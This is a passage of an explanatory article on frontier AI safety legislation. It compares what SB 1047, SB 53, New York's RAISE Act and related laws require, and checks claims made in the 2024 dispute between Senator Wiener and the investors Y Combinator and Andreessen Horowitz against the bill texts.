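# Open letters and disputes over accuracy in the fight over frontier AI laws

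## What frontier AI bills require and how they are argued over in public

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024, legislators in several American states, Congress and the European Union have worked on laws aimed at those companies in particular. A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts duties on the developers of frontier models, mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, for example from an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack that takes down a power grid. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI in general, has included rules for the largest models since 2024.

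People who want these bills passed, weakened or stopped make much of their case in open letters, which are addressed to a named person or body but also published. Those who disagree often reply in public too, and they commonly accuse the other side of misstating what a bill requires or would cost. Whether the accusation is correct depends on the bill's wording, often as it stood in a particular week.

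### What the bills contain

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had almost every element that later bills kept, softened or dropped. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the official analysis for a hearing on 18 June that year, sets out its requirements. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, the developer had to write a safety plan, called a "safety and security protocol". The plan had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", name the tests behind that assurance, and describe when the developer would shut the model down. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage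 from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it.

At release, the developer also had to assess the finished model, add reasonable safeguards and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers had 72 hours to report to a new state office any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model near the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be roughly $10 million and $30 million.

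Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, which is mostly about disclosure. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety plan, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. They have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a thin plan can satisfy the law if the developer publishes it and carries it out.

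There is a reasoned case for such a light law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to collect evidence. In its account, the companies design the safeguards and disclose how they work, because they hold most of the expertise. Public bodies check these disclosures, and later rules build on the findings. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. He also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

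New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction during its passage. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 carried fines of up to $10 million and $30 million and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The lawyers Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues reported in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with legislators cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

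The requirement for outside audits has had the most unsettled history. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, an audit requirement was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text, and New York's legislators took a similar one out of the RAISE Act. Illinois kept its requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the third such state law and the first to require independent audits. The audit requirement takes effect in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*,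 reported the signing from Chicago on the 6th.

CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, also found that the "kill switch", SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, had lost support and was missing from the newer state bills. But in November 2026 Newsom's own administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

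### Deciding who is covered

Each of these laws needs a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. The usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most American bills set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU AI Act sets it at 10^25, a tenth as much.

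According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need some 10,000 of the chips for a year to reach 10^26. That threshold is a total number of operations, not a rate. Even specialists confuse the two. CSIS, for example, spells out the unit as operations per second. SB 1047 made them easy to confuse by using both, since it also put duties on the operators of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations *per second*.

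Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for counting the operations used in training, even though the worry is about danger. Compute tracks capability fairly well, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. It is also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies. Better measures of risk tend to come too late to trigger duties that begin before training, because nobody can test a model's dangerous abilities before it exists or count its users before release.

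Compute thresholds also have well-known weaknesses. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a fixed threshold covers fewer capable models over time, and compute doesn't indicate how people will use a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that developers increasingly spend computing power when a model answers questions, not only during training. Both works recommend compute as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and the California report advises against using it alone.

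SB 53's full duties fall on developers that pass 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the Assembly committee's analysis, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report, so CSIS is not quite right to describe the law as covering only companies that meet both. Few models are involved either way. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

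Thresholds become harder to defend once someone other than the original developer changes the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by another company. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1 percent of the original compute. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible unless the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model just over the 10^26 threshold, a customer could add almost a third of the original training compute before responsibility shifted. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning. It compared a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) for GPT-4's training with OpenAI's statement that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens.

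The difficulty is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Publication helps research and competition, but developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. SB 1047's shutdown requirement therefore applied only to copies the developer controlled. Its duty to guard against unreasonable risk also covered versions fine-tuned below the bill's threshold.

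### From introduction to signature

SB 53 took a fairly typical route through California's legislature. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025 and steered it through. Americans ordinarily call the legislator who does this the sponsor, but California's own papers use "author" and list the outside groups behind a bill separately. For SB 53, the floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models*, records that the Senate passed the bill on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September. In between, Wiener proposed new transparency duties in July, and further amendments followed on 5 September. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again. It agreed by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed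 the bill on 29 September.

Open letters can usefully ask for different things at different stages of a bill. Before a committee hearing, a company can object to a particular clause and hope that members will rewrite it. After the final vote in California, only the governor is left to persuade, and he can sign or veto the bill but not edit it. New York's governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in its next session, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the member states' governments negotiate a common text, and no single official can veto the result. Argument there also continues after enactment, because the AI Act states its duties for the largest models broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

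Much of the persuading happens in private meetings, which leave little for anyone else to check. With an open letter, the number and standing of the signatories become part of the argument. The letter also puts a position on record, so critics can quote it years later or publish a reply. Wiener did the latter in 2024, when he answered the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz over SB 1047.

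Official documents also cite open letters. The Assembly committee opened its SB 1047 analysis with three paragraphs from "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter by current and former employees of AI companies, and later quoted two more letters about AI risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the employees' letter in its discussion of whistleblowers. Legislators and their advisers did read the letters, though these citations don't prove that the letters changed any clause.

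### Four kinds of claim

Sorting the claims by what could settle them makes disputes over accuracy easier to follow. For example, a hypothetical bill might cover models that cost over $100 million to train.

A textual claim is about what the bill says, such as "This bill applies to every startup that fine-tunes a model." A careful reader can often settle such a claim in an afternoon by checking the bill itself, usually its definitions.

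A legal-effect claim is about how courts or officials would apply a bill's wording. An example is "If a criminal strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer will be liable." The text matters but may not be enough to judge the claim, particularly when the claim depends on a word such as "reasonable". Rulings on similar wording and guidance from the enforcing agency help, but only enforcement or a court's decision really settles it. Before a bill passes, two competent lawyers can therefore disagree without either misleading anyone.

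Some claims are forecasts of what people or companies would do if a bill passed, such as "A third of the state's AI companies will leave within two years." If the bill passes, researchers can test this forecast against company registrations and hiring data, ideally by comparing the state with a similar one without the law. If the governor vetoes the bill, no one can test the forecast, but readers can still examine the reasoning and data behind it.

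Motive claims are about why someone takes a side, as in "The big laboratories support this bill because it will crush their smaller rivals." Internal documents could settle such a claim, and lobbying records or a change of position can give it some support, but it can seldom be proved. It is also irrelevant to whether the laboratories have described the bill correctly, since people with selfish motives can read a statute accurately.

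A single sentence can mix claims about a bill's text, claims that depend on definitions, and forecasts. In one sentence of its defence of SB 1047, the committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime, banned AI above a compute threshold, or imposed exorbitant costs on startups. The bill's text supports the denial of a ban, because the prohibition on release depended on risk, not size. Whether the bill created a licensing regime depends partly on what counts as a licence, since developers would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate from 2028. The claim about costs is a forecast, so reading the bill cannot confirm it.

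A fair test of a claim about a bill's text also compares it with the version in print when the claim was made, not the version that became law. The claim that SB 53 required outside audits was right in August 2025 but wrong in October. Even a careful account can differ from the final law. Levi and colleagues described the RAISE Act before the final amendments were public, and said so. Their summary includes smaller models distilled from larger ones (trained on a larger model's output) and sets the bar for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. By CSIS's account, the final text dropped distillation and lowered the figure to 50. Official documents need the same care, because they may not describe the text in print. The committee's June 2024 analysis, for example, described SB 1047 "as proposed to be amended".

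The federal bill at the centre of the main disputes is the FRONTIER Act, which the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026) lists among its sources as House bill 9925.

| Bill | Place | Dates | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Before the legislature in 2024 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Introduced 7 January 2025; final vote 13 September 2025 | Law; Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 |
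| RAISE Act | New York | Passed June 2025 | Law; Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, with amendments to follow |
| FRONTIER Act | US Congress | 2026 | Introduced in the House; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted first |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Proposed 2021; adopted 2024 | Law; in force since August 2024 |

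## Senator Wiener against Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, 2024

State senator Scott Wiener's dispute with two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors ran from May to August 2024, while the legislature was still rewriting SB 1047. Y Combinator, an incubator, is in Wiener's San Francisco district. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI. Wiener accused both of misstating the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz later accused him of the same. Both accusations had some merit. The bill's text changed five times between June and August, and some of the investors' claims would have been fair in May but were wrong by the time they made them.

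### The letters and the June amendments

Wiener wrote first, publishing *An Open Letter to the AI Community* on 20 May after several weeks of criticism on social media (Wiener, 2024). He denied that the bill banned any model, required a licence, allowed private lawsuits or threatened anyone with prison for training or releasing a model. He said he had personally rejected harsher ideas, including automatic liability for any damage a model caused. He also admitted that some critics were right that the wording might burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definitions.

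The first changes to SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), appeared in an amended text on 5 June. Until then the bill had applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computing power. The amendment deleted the performance test and added a condition that the computing power cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes a statement in which Wiener said the bill left startups free to innovate "without any new burdens".

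The hearing on 18 June before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection led to a second round of amendments. The committee rewrote the shutdown duty, redefined "developer" and set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. It also removed the "limited duty exemption", under which a developer could certify before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the amended bill to 20 June.

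The investors made their opposition public in the same week. On 19 June Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024), which urged listeners to call their Assembly members. Y Combinator's letter followed. According to the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), more than 140 founders of AI startups signed it, and it was the incubator's first public statement on the bill. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counts 140 companies instead of founders. Andreessen Horowitz also launched a campaign website, which, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development" and offered a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

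On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied to both in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, which went through their claims under headings such as "False claim that SB 1047 creates new liability for startups". He complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. A few days later he told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

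Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He rejected the charge of fearmongering and argued, citing specific sections, that Wiener's description of the bill did not match its text. The letter is the most careful statement of the investors' case. It appeared after the bill had been amended again, so the two sides were often reading different versions.

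| Date in 2024 | Statement | Latest version of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Wiener's open letter | 16 May |
| 19 June | Midha's interview | 5 June |
| 21 June | Politico reports Y Combinator's letter | 20 June, a day old |
| 1 July | Wiener's reply | 20 June |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz's answer | 3 July |

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's most alarming claim was that a penalty of perjury would mean that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

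The bill did contain a perjury clause. According to the official summary at the head of the California Legislature's 5 June text, the bill expanded the scope of the crime of perjury. Under the June text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed, a developer had to certify its compliance within 30 days of releasing a covered model (the bill's term for a model above its thresholds). It had to certify again each year, in a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The annual certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them.

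Perjury is a narrow crime, however. Wiener described it as knowingly making a false statement under oath, and wrote that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model do not count. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that this was "generally correct" and added only that the technical standard is wilfulness, which includes knowledge of the facts in question. Suppose an officer certifies that tests found the model to be little help with cyberattacks, and six months later criminals use it to take down a power grid. If the officer believed the test results, that is not perjury, however terrible the damage. If the officer had read an internal report of successful attacks and swore that no such report existed, it could be. Y Combinator's sentence was false because it implied that the honest officer would go to jail.

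Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument, which was that an officer would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody can measure well and choose which remote dangers to mention. The firm feared prosecutions for leaving something out. It also predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* raises a similar worry about how a team could swear that it had "appropriate" protections when leading researchers disagree about what those are.

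This argument has some support in California law that the firm did not mention in its letter. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to one the speaker knows to be false. So signing an unqualified assurance that a model was safe might have been risky. But the bill called for an assessment of risk, and an officer who presented an estimate as an estimate would not be making an unqualified statement. Andreessen Horowitz was probably right that the clause would make lawyers cautious, but it gave no good reason to expect convictions of people who told the truth as they saw it.

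The timing of the June amendments may have added to the unease. The 5 June text had protected a developer who wrongly claimed the limited duty exemption in good faith, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the rest of the bill. When the committee abolished the exemption, it also removed this protection but kept the perjury clause. A founder who compared the two versions would have seen the only express allowance for honest error disappear, although the definition of perjury still excluded such errors.

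Andreessen Horowitz's own statements on the subject varied in accuracy. The introduction to the interview with Midha correctly warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency could lead to jail for perjury. Further down the same page, Midha wrongly suggested that founders would "risk jail time" over what other people did with their models. He also claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for the listed harms. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, points out that the text asked only for "reasonable assurance" and defined this as less than full or practical certainty. Lovely is right about the text as it stood that day, but the definition was only two weeks old. Before 5 June, a developer who wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and Midha's complaint about proving a negative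 would have been much more accurate.

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz also quoted the firm's claim differently. Wiener quoted it as saying the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers", which matches the interview page. In its August letter, the firm defended the sentence but quoted it as ending "on startups and their founders". It cited no source for this version, which may come from another statement. The wording on the interview page was accurate for developers subject to the bill, if "in some cases" means cases of lying, but Wiener objected that it implied startups were among those developers. The August version states that startups would be liable, which was the point in dispute, and the firm defended it as evident from the bill's plain text.

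Legislators removed the perjury clause in August, too late to stop the claim from spreading. The Nation (2024) reported on 15 August that detractors were warning of jail for startup founders over "innocent paperwork mistakes". That warning was further from the bill's text than anything Y Combinator had written.

### Whether the bill reached startups

Wiener wrote in May that the bill did not apply to "the vast majority of startups", and by July that it did not apply to startups at all. The May version is easier to defend because SB 1047 had no exemption for young or small companies, as Andreessen Horowitz correctly noted. The bill classified models by computing power and cost, so a well-funded new company that trained a large enough model would have had the same duties as Google.

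Very few companies were near that size. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, and the main test also required the $100 million cost. The *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) from NVCA, the venture capital trade association, counted over 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020. If Wiener was right about the compute, none of them could have released a covered model by that summer.

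Andreessen Horowitz nevertheless wrote that even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". Its evidence was that many startups, including several in its own portfolio, had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted the market price of the computing power used to train a model, not the money a company had raised. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a startup that raised $150 million could make three training runs at $30 million each. Each model would use only 3 × 10^25 operations, so none of the three would meet either condition. The firm's fundraising figures therefore did not support its claim about training costs.

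Midha had asked in June whether the cost of data, researchers' salaries or earlier training runs would count towards the $100 million. The 5 June text already excluded data and salaries, since it counted only the cost of computing power at average cloud prices, but it was fairer to ask whether failed runs counted.

The investors' forecast that the thresholds would soon catch many startups was also flawed. Midha argued that better algorithms would let cheaper models match the abilities of a 10^26 model, so the threshold would expand to cover them. That would have been true under the performance test, but the legislature had deleted it two weeks earlier. Without the test, greater efficiency would have allowed capable models to fall outside the bill. Falling prices for computing power would have had the same effect, since the bill would not cover a 10^26 training run that cost less than $100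 million.

The August letter repeated the argument using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It compared the bill with export controls of the 1990s that would apply to today's smartphones, and gave an iPhone 14's speed as 15.8 trillion operations per second. But those controls limited a machine's speed, while SB 1047 counted the total operations performed in training. At its stated speed, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

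Andreessen Horowitz did catch a real error about fine-tuning, though. Wiener had written that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". The July text, as Orrick (2024) quotes it, also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the fine-tuning cost. Wiener left this clause out of his summary, but he knew about it, because elsewhere in the same letter he mentioned companies that use "massive amounts of compute" for fine-tuning.

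The fine-tuning clause would have affected few startups in 2024. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, reaching its threshold would have cost $30 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the original compute. By that estimate, a typical job on a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^24 operations and cost $1 million, a thirtieth of the threshold.

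The clause could have covered more companies over time. As computing power became cheaper, more startups could have afforded 3 × 10^25 operations, and from 2027 the new Frontier Model Division could have lowered that threshold. The final version that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), addressed both possibilities by limiting the clause to fine-tuning that also cost more than $10 million. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's co-sponsors, stresses that no agency could have changed that figure.

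The table applies the two texts to a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's covered model. The prices and the lower threshold in the last row are hypothetical.

| Case | Fine-tuning compute | Cost | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 2024 prices | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | No developer duties | No developer duties |
| Very heavy fine-tuning, 2024 prices | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | Full duties | Full duties |
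| Very heavy fine-tuning after prices fall by 80 percent | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $6 million | Full duties | No developer duties |
| Regulator lowers the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, 2024 prices | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | $2 million | Full duties | No developer duties |

The $10 million floor made no difference to anyone at 2024 prices. It would have protected startups if computing power became cheaper or the regulator became stricter, the two dangers Andreessen Horowitz had described. But the firm exaggerated the regulator's freedom when it wrote that the bill put no "guardrails" on changes to the thresholds. Under the June text, updates had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and the regulator could not change the $100 million figure.

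The firm also misused the fine-tuning threshold. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4, and predicted that the number of models under the law would at least triple within a year. But developers had trained those three from scratch, and the fine-tuning clause applied only to fine-tuning a model already above the main threshold. As late as May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above the main compute threshold.

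The firm's broadest claim was that anyone who had access to a covered model and modified it "in any way" would be subject to the law. It correctly pointed out that the definition of a "covered model derivative" had no threshold, so it included copies with even the smallest changes. But the claim was false, because the bill's main duties fell on the "developer". According to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), the July text defined the developer as whoever performed the initial training or fine-tuned a model above the bill's threshold. The broad definition of a derivative made the original developer responsible for more, but a startup did not become a developer by connecting the model to a customer database.

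Y Combinator's suggestion that the bill might apply to "pedestrian software" such as Google's search algorithm was also false. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but its size and cost tests excluded ordinary programs.

### Escaping the bill by leaving California

Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California "will be free from this burden as written", and that this would give AI companies a strong incentive to leave. Wiener replied that SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, in the same way as the state's data privacy laws. Andreessen Horowitz then observed that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in the state, deal with Californians or have any other connection with California.

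The firm was right about the text. The June version defined a developer as a "person" who performed the training, and a person as almost any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentioned California. The California Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, expressly defines the businesses it regulates as ones that do business in the state. SB 1047's drafters could have copied that phrase, but they hadn't by July, and the final definitions of "developer" and "person" lacked it too.

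Y Combinator's claim that SB 1047 did not apply to companies outside California was still false as a description of the text. The bill did not mention location, so as written it applied to a developer in Texas exactly as it applied to one in San Francisco.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that, given that silence, a judge might apply the courts' presumption that a state's laws do not govern conduct outside its borders. A company that trained its models outside California might then avoid SB 1047's duties. The firm also argued that the bill would place an unconstitutional burden on commerce between states, citing opinions from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. But in that case the court let stand a California law that set conditions for pork sold in the state, even when farmers in other states had raised the pigs.

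By that reasoning, California could probably have set conditions for AI models offered to its residents, so Wiener's account of the bill's effect is plausible for any company that wanted Californian customers. It is less plausible for duties that began before training, such as writing a safety plan, if the company was in another state and kept the model to itself. Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024) noted that the July text banned releasing dangerous models for commercial or public use but did not mention private use, which left it unclear whether the ban covered in-house models. Both sides' readings were arguable, and no court ruled on them.

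The firm's best example of companies reacting to regulation fits Wiener's argument better than its own. It noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products from the European Union because of EU rules. Both are American companies, so moving their headquarters would not have helped them. The example suggests that some developers might have stopped serving California, which is a different claim from Y Combinator's. Forecasting how many companies would leave, and what that would cost the state, is a matter for the economic studies.

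### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

According to Wiener's reply, Y Combinator also warned that the bill's "kill switch" and its safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". In this debate, "open source" usually meant open-weight models. Developers cannot recall published weights, so a law that required them to be able to switch off every copy would have stopped them from publishing weights at all.

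The text before June allowed this reading. The California Legislature's marked-up version shows that "full shutdown" had meant stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the possession of "a person", which covered anyone, including a student who had downloaded the model in Berlin. The 5 June amendment replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. That version also had an exception for models released under certain standard licences, in wording that the Chamber of Commerce reasonably called difficult to interpret.

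The much simpler 20 June version defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown into its hardware, so nobody would download a model containing a kill switch. Wiener wrote in July that he believed the bill had never required developers to keep control over copies that had left their possession. He had written much the same in May, so this was clearly his intention, but the May text did not guarantee it. The fear about the shutdown duty was based on a fair reading of the bill until the June amendments made that reading wrong.

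In August Andreessen Horowitz tried to revive the objection to the shutdown requirement. The firm noted that the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model", so the duty to shut down a covered model had no such limit. This was grammatically correct, but the bill counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so the limit did protect developers from having to shut down other people's downloads. The missing limit therefore mattered mostly for the developer's own original. The California Legislature still closed the gap in the final text, which refers to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

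The firm also claimed that every model would in practice need a kill switch, because nobody could know before training whether a model would fall under the bill. This claim is hard to accept because both tests depended on the amount of computing power and its price at the start of training, which a company has to plan before it spends $100 million.

Opponents had a stronger argument about open-weight models, based on the developer's duty to guard against unreasonable risk rather than on shutdown. That duty extended to copies that other people had fine-tuned below the threshold. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't watch for misuse or cut users off, as it could if it offered the model only through its own servers, and users can train the safeguards away. If a future model could give real help with a biological weapon, its developer might have been able to sell access to it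 legally but not to publish it.

R Street's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicted that it would phase out open models near the frontier over time. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called the bill's requirements technically infeasible and warned that they would reduce access to the most advanced models. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, accepted in its August letter that safety is a shared responsibility but wanted the law to allocate that responsibility in a "tailored and proportionate" way.

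Wiener answered that the bill would affect only dangerous models. He wrote in May that he wanted to protect open release "in the vast majority of cases", and that future models might never develop the capabilities in question. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the most capable models would become dangerous and, if they did, whether the public should get the weights. Amending the definition of a shutdown could not settle that disagreement. The claim of a "de facto ban" was false for the open models of 2024, but the prediction that the bill would gradually restrict open release of frontier models was defensible.

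Wiener oversold what the bill offered in return. He wrote in July that it had been amended "to offer protections for open source", and Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill had none. The firm was wrong, because the June text limited the shutdown duty and gave the open-source community a seat on the supervising board and an advisory committee. But the possible tax credits needed separate legislation and were meant for developers of models below the bill's thresholds.

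### Liability beyond existing law

Both investors warned that SB 1047 would expose developers to new liability. Wiener replied that anyone injured by an AI model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. He called the liability in his bill "profoundly smaller" because only the attorney general could bring a case. He added that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

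That last statement was wrong. Under the June text, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer, or to order the deletion of a model, when there was an imminent risk or threat to public safety, even if no catastrophe had occurred. The text also provided for civil penalties, apparently without requiring any harm or imminent risk. Wiener's own May letter had mentioned both powers. According to Calvin, the August changes included a new rule that limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. This change would have been unnecessary if Wiener's July description had been accurate.

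Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability is smaller than Wiener suggested. Contracts govern most uses of software, and California courts generally do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. This argument is sound for an accounting program that loses a client money, but it matters less for SB 1047, which was concerned with mass deaths and with damage of $500 million or more. A contract between a developer and its customer would not usually stop the family of someone killed in an attack from suing. The limit on negligence claims might have mattered after a cyberattack that caused only financial losses.

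The firm's argument was stronger when it listed duties that tort law does not impose. A person who sues for negligence has to show harm. Under SB 1047, a developer would have broken the law by failing to write a safety plan, or from 2028 by releasing a model without an auditor's certificate, even if nobody was hurt. The bill also stated that its duties were cumulative, meaning they added to existing law without replacing any of it. The claim that SB 1047 created new liability was true for developers above the thresholds but false for startups below them, and Wiener had framed the question around startups in his heading.

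Wiener also argued that specific duties would make tort law's standard clearer, a point the August letter did not really answer. Tort law already expects "reasonable care" from an AI developer, but no court had explained what that means for a frontier model. A developer that had followed the specific duties could show a jury its tests and safeguards. Under the cumulative clause, however, following SB 1047 would not have been a complete defence against a private lawsuit.

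The legal arguments reflected a disagreement over who should answer for misuse. Y Combinator wanted responsibility to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". He compared the bill to a law that held carmakers liable for every accident involving a car that its driver had modified. The comparison was accurate in that the June text made the original developer responsible for safeguards on versions that others had changed. It was wrong about "every accident", because the bill covered only critical harms and required only reasonable safeguards against them. The final text went further towards Midha's position by excluding any harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing a model.

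## Estimates of what frontier AI bills would cost

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), dated 12 August, concludes that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move away because of SB 1047. This seemed to confirm Y Combinator's warning that AI companies would have a reason to leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led the business coalition against the bill, hosts the study on its website and publicised it in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

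Encina's second key finding is that the loss would be "difficult" to quantify. The study never estimates how many companies or jobs would go.

### How Encina reached its conclusion

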